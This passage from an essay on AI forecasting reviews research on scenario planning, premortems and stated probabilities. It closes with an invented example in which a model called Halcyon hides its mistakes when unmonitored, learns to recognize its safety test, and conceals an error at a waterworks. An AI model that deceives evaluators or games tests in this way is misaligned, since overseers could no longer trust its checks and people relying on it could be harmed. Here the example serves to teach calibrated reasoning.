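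Both studies used students, whereas *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied transport executives, planners and other experts who were advising American agencies on real projects for the next 30 years. At a port, the experts judged 15 possible investments before and after a day of discussing several scenarios. They changed 69% of their judgments, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%.

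Working with only one scenario shifted experts' opinions toward investments that were useful in it. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% across all investments. After participants at a federal agency saw several scenarios, the share of recommendations to commit to specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. Still, the results suggest that a set of AI scenarios might improve officials' plans without improving their forecasts.

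Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, found that a balanced pair of scenarios could do harm. They showed 68 business students charts of 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. They had generated the demand as random noise around a fixed average of 125 units, so the best forecast for the next week was always 125. Two of the three groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, such as one describing good reviews and one describing a dispute with a supplier.

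| What the forecaster had | Average error (units) |
|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 |
| Charts and a mildly worded pair of scenarios | 24.3 |
| Charts and a strongly worded pair of scenarios | 23.4 |
| Charts only, using forecasting software | 10.7 |

Even without scenarios, the students gave too much weight to the last week on the chart. Those with scenarios seem to have believed the one that matched that week and discounted the other. On the steadier charts, for each unit of difference between the last week and the average, forecasts moved by about 1.1 units without scenarios and 1.5 with them. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either, yet the students who received them rated their usefulness above 4 out of 5.

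This was a hard test, because the demand was pure noise and no scenario could have helped anyone predict it. A scenario that contains some accurate information might do better. But readers of AI scenarios also have a recent trend in mind. After a month of impressive new models, they may believe the fast scenario and skim the slow one, then do the opposite after a disappointing month.

Reading opposite scenarios can also make people's forecasts more extreme. In two experiments on product demand and a stock index, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*) asked people what would happen if a given scenario came true. Those who had also seen an opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, although the second scenario should have made no difference. The two endings of *AI 2027* could affect readers in the same way, so that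 the rescue seems more complete to those who have also read about the catastrophe.

Authors also have a reason to keep their scenarios close together. Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects*, studied teams pitching new projects with a best and a worst case. A small gap between the two made decision-makers trust the team's expertise more. An author who says AI could arrive in three to thirty years may therefore look less expert than one who says four to seven, even if the wider range reflects the real uncertainty.

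### Explaining a different outcome

Reading someone else's alternative takes little effort, but Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked students to write an explanation themselves. The students received the case histories of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including four answers from each to a test of risk-taking. Two of each man's answers were risky and two were cautious, so the data showed no link between risk-taking and success.

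Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why there might be no connection. Others explained two of these three possibilities, one after the other. All 307 then gave their own view of the link on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 meaning none.

| What students explained | Average answer |
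|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| A negative link only | 5.9 |
| No link only | 8.1 |
| A positive link only | 10.1 |
| Any two of the three | 8.2 to 8.9, depending on the pair |

Explaining a positive or a negative link shifted students' views about two points toward that link, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Explaining the absence of a link made almost no difference. Explaining a second possibility returned students' views to roughly those of students who had explained nothing. The second possibility didn't have to be the opposite of the first, since students who explained a positive link and then the absence of a link ended up with the same views as those who explained a positive and a negative link.

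When students gave reasons for their answers, those who had explained two possibilities were as likely to mention the third as either of those two. Apparently, having to explain one alternative led them to think of others, not simply to compromise between the two they had explained.

In a second experiment, 548 students read about two school football teams, Norwood and Medway, and explained a narrow or a convincing win for one of them. Explaining a convincing Norwood win made that team seem more likely to win. But students who explained both a convincing and a narrow Norwood win showed no such bias, even though both explanations favoured Norwood and they remembered facts more favourable to Norwood than students who had explained nothing did. Readers of an AI scenario might therefore benefit from explaining a different route to the same ending, as well as a different ending.

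Hirt and Markman found in a third experiment that the remedy depends on how plausible the alternative seems. Explaining an implausible alternative, such as a robot rebellion on New Year's Day, probably does nothing to reduce a hopeful AI scenario's influence on the reader. The remedy also removes only the bias that the first explanation produced. Students who explained nothing still saw a positive link that wasn't in the data, presumably because they already thought of firefighters as brave, and the second explanation returned people to that belief.

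By contrast, when Tetlock's experts considered several detailed futures, they gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The question format may explain part of the difference. On a single scale from Norwood to Medway, raising one team's chance lowers the other's, whereas Tetlock's experts could raise the probability of every future at once. Readers who explain a second outcome should therefore assign probabilities to all the outcomes together and make them total 100%.

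### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, people suppose that their plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the method, recommends it to teams because members with doubts can voice them without seeming disloyal. Scenario scrutiny also looks for the weak point in a plan, but its author is trying to make the story succeed.

Supporters usually cite experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. People gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. When the certainty was the same, it made little difference whether the event was in the past or the future. This is evidence that people list more reasons when asked "it failed, so why?" than when asked "why might it fail?", but it doesn't show that the longer list contains the real cause.

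In 2010 Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by asking students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than they had thought, and the experiment couldn't show whether it was.

Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *Reasons for Confidence*, people chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and gave the probability that they were right. Some first had to write down every reason for and against both answers, which the researchers expected to reduce overconfidence. In that study and later ones, reasons against a favoured answer changed people's confidence more than reasons for it. That supports asking only for reasons against, as the premortem does, at least for people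 who start out overconfident.

For people who aren't, it can go too far. In September 2022, Hickman tried to forecast whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he could lose the post, such as dying, retiring or being deposed, and gave each a small probability. Together, these left Xi a 72% chance of staying, while the average forecaster on the same platform gave him 94%. Xi stayed in the post. She concluded that listing ways to lose power is useful, but that it is too easy to keep adding them and very hard to judge how unlikely each one is.

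A premortem can also leave a forecast unchanged. The students who wrote worst-case stories about their assignments listed plenty of problems but still expected to finish early. A premortem therefore seems most useful for finding missing steps, and the forecaster then has to estimate the probability of each one separately. Someone writing a hopeful scenario could ask why the treaty had collapsed by 2033, and someone writing a gloomy one could ask why nothing terrible had happened by then.

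### Probabilities in place of storylines

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that energy analysts should rely much less on storylines. Past projections of energy use had been consistently overconfident. Analysts tried to show the uncertainty by publishing several detailed storylines without probabilities, but Morgan and Keith thought this was more likely to narrow people's view of the future. They argued that the more detailed a storyline is, the harder it is to imagine other routes to the same level of emissions. They wanted projections that state probabilities and suit a particular decision-maker's needs.

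When an author states probabilities as numbers, readers at least know what the author means. Hickman describes how Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, asked 23 NATO analysts in the 1960s to turn phrases from intelligence reports into percentages. "Probable" could mean 30% to one of them and 80% to another. An AI scenario that describes a treaty as "plausible" is at least as easy to misunderstand.

Overconfidence also depends on how forecasters are asked for their estimates. Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the whole range of possible answers into intervals and had people estimate the chance that the truth lay in each. In three experiments, this significantly reduced overconfidence compared with asking for a single range. People who had done it once also considered a broader range of values when they later gave ordinary estimates. Before starting an AI scenario, readers could divide 100% among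 "AGI by 2028", "2029 to 2032", "2033 to 2045" and "later or never", so that they also consider periods the scenario doesn't describe.

The usual objection is that nobody knows enough to give such numbers. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts can't agree on the probabilities, or even on what could happen. Hickman, for example, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 16.1% when she broke it down into one set of steps, and at 1.7% when she used a colleague's set, which she also found plausible. A reader who saw only one of these figures would think she knew far more than she did.

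Some researchers therefore want planners to rely less on probability. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, changes the standard method so that people expect to be surprised. In support, he reports a controlled experiment that compared different ways of expressing uncertainty, including "probable" and "plausible", when people assigned extreme outcomes to combinations of driving forces. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing on triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Officials can watch for these triggers without estimating how likely they are.

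But planners who refuse to state odds still act on them. An agency that spends ten times as much preparing for one scenario as for another has made a judgment about likelihood, importance or both, and nobody can check it. Brookings also warns that people given several scenarios often anchor on one of them. Publishing both of Hickman's figures, with the steps behind each, seems better than publishing one or neither, because readers can then see how uncertain the forecaster is and which steps they would have to argue about.

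Sarma and colleagues make a different complaint, that officials can't tell from a bare 20% whether anything they do would change it. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the forecast would differ under another investment or diplomatic strategy. The odds attached to the five plans in *AI 2040* are close to this kind of conditional forecast.

### A list of claims that outsiders grade

Authors can keep the story and publish a list of gradable claims beside it, each with a deadline, a rule for deciding whether it came true, and a probability. Here is an invented entry:

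> By 31 December 2030, the American and Chinese governments will both have published the text of an agreement that lets foreign inspectors into AI data centres. **Probability: 6%.** A secret agreement does not count. Three judges whom the authors did not choose will decide whether the forecast came true.

The entry does part of the grading in advance. The authors can't later count a vague joint statement as a treaty or say that the story never really predicted one. Readers also learn that the event on which a hopeful chapter depends probably won't happen.

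Outside judges are useful because people who know how something turned out tend to think they saw it coming. Roese and Vohs (2012) warn that this hindsight bias makes people fix on a single cause and ignore other reasonable explanations. Asking people to consider other causes for the same outcome can reduce the bias. A judge who finds that AI research has sped up should ask whether more chips or an easier benchmark could explain it before accepting the scenario's explanation. Outsiders are prone to this bias too, but they have less to gain from a generous verdict.

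Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting, since without them nobody can check whether events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They also want influential models to be tested as critically as climate models are, and say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

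A list can mislead by selection, just as a story can. Authors may fill it with benchmark scores, which are easy to grade, and leave out whether an AI has the intended goals, which is hard to grade. The list should include every necessary step, even if the rule for grading it is clumsy. Placement also matters. Hamamoto misread the odds for *AI 2040*, which appeared in supplements. A probability printed beside the paragraph it qualifies would be harder to miss.

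### One hopeful paragraph, rewritten

The following paragraph is invented, as are all the odds that follow.

> In March 2029 a testing institute in Rotterdam finds that Halcyon, the strongest AI model in the world, hides its mistakes when it thinks nobody is checking. Its developer cancels the launch and sends the test to two rivals, whose models have the same fault. All three companies wait until engineers find a fix in September. Halcyon goes on sale that November. By 2031 it has designed six new antibiotics, and in a clinic in Accra a nurse named Efua Mensah gives the first dose to a boy who would have died.

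The scenario supports the broad claim that companies will find and fix a dangerous fault before they release their models. The reader first identifies which steps in the scenario the claim depends on, then estimates the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| In the paragraph | Role | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the fault before the launch | Necessary step | 80% |
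| The developer cancels the launch | Necessary step | 60% |
| Both rivals wait as well | Necessary step | 50% |
| The cure removes the fault | Necessary step | 70% |
| Rotterdam, the months, the antibiotics, the nurse | Incidental detail | Not needed |

If the leading models share such a fault, the chance of all four steps is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 17%.

The paragraph also doesn't explain why two rivals would give up months of sales, or mention a fourth company that never received the test. Most importantly, it doesn't explain how anyone knows the fix worked. Halcyon hid its mistakes when it thought nobody was checking, so a model that passes every check may be fixed or may have become better at noticing checks.

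An adverse version should change as little as possible and get the same amount of detail:

> In March 2029 a testing institute in Rotterdam finds that Halcyon, the strongest AI model in the world, hides its mistakes when it detects no monitoring. Its developer cancels the launch and sends the test to two rivals, whose models have the same fault. All three companies wait until their models pass in September. By the time Halcyon goes on sale that November, it has learned to recognize the test. In 2031 it hides an error at a waterworks for nine days, and a nurse named Ruth Calder runs out of beds at a hospital in Leeds.

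Opposed stories can exaggerate each other, so the reader should write down her odds before she reads this version. She also needs to define serious harm, for example as more than 100 deaths from concealed mistakes by the end of 2031. The table covers every way the four steps could go, and its last column accounts for the possibility that a faulty model does no serious harm by then.

| What happens | Her odds before the adverse version | Her odds after it | Chance of no serious harm in that case |
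|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds the fault before the launch | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| The developer knows and launches anyway | 32% | 32% | 40% |
| The developer waits but a rival launches | 24% | 24% | 50% |
| All three wait, but the cure only hides the fault | 7% | 14% | 40% |
| All three wait, and the cure works | 17% | 10% | 95% |

Multiplying each chance in the second column by the one in the last column and adding the results gives about a 52% chance of avoiding serious harm. If the hopeful paragraph had left her 75% sure, she should lower that to 52%, because her own odds for the steps don't support more.

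The adverse version then gives her one new reason to worry, which is that training a model to pass a test could teach it to recognize the test. She lowers her estimate of the chance that the cure works from 70% to 40%, and her overall figure falls to about 48%. The hopeful course of events, in which the cure works and no serious harm follows, now has a 9% chance, and so does the one in which the cure only hides the fault and people die.

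Other readers will put different numbers in the table, and a reader who already knew that models can learn to recognize tests shouldn't change hers at all. For the reader in this example, the new reason justifies a drop of four percentage points. If her confidence falls to 25% after she reads the second paragraph, the other 23 points of the drop come from the detail about the hospital in Leeds.
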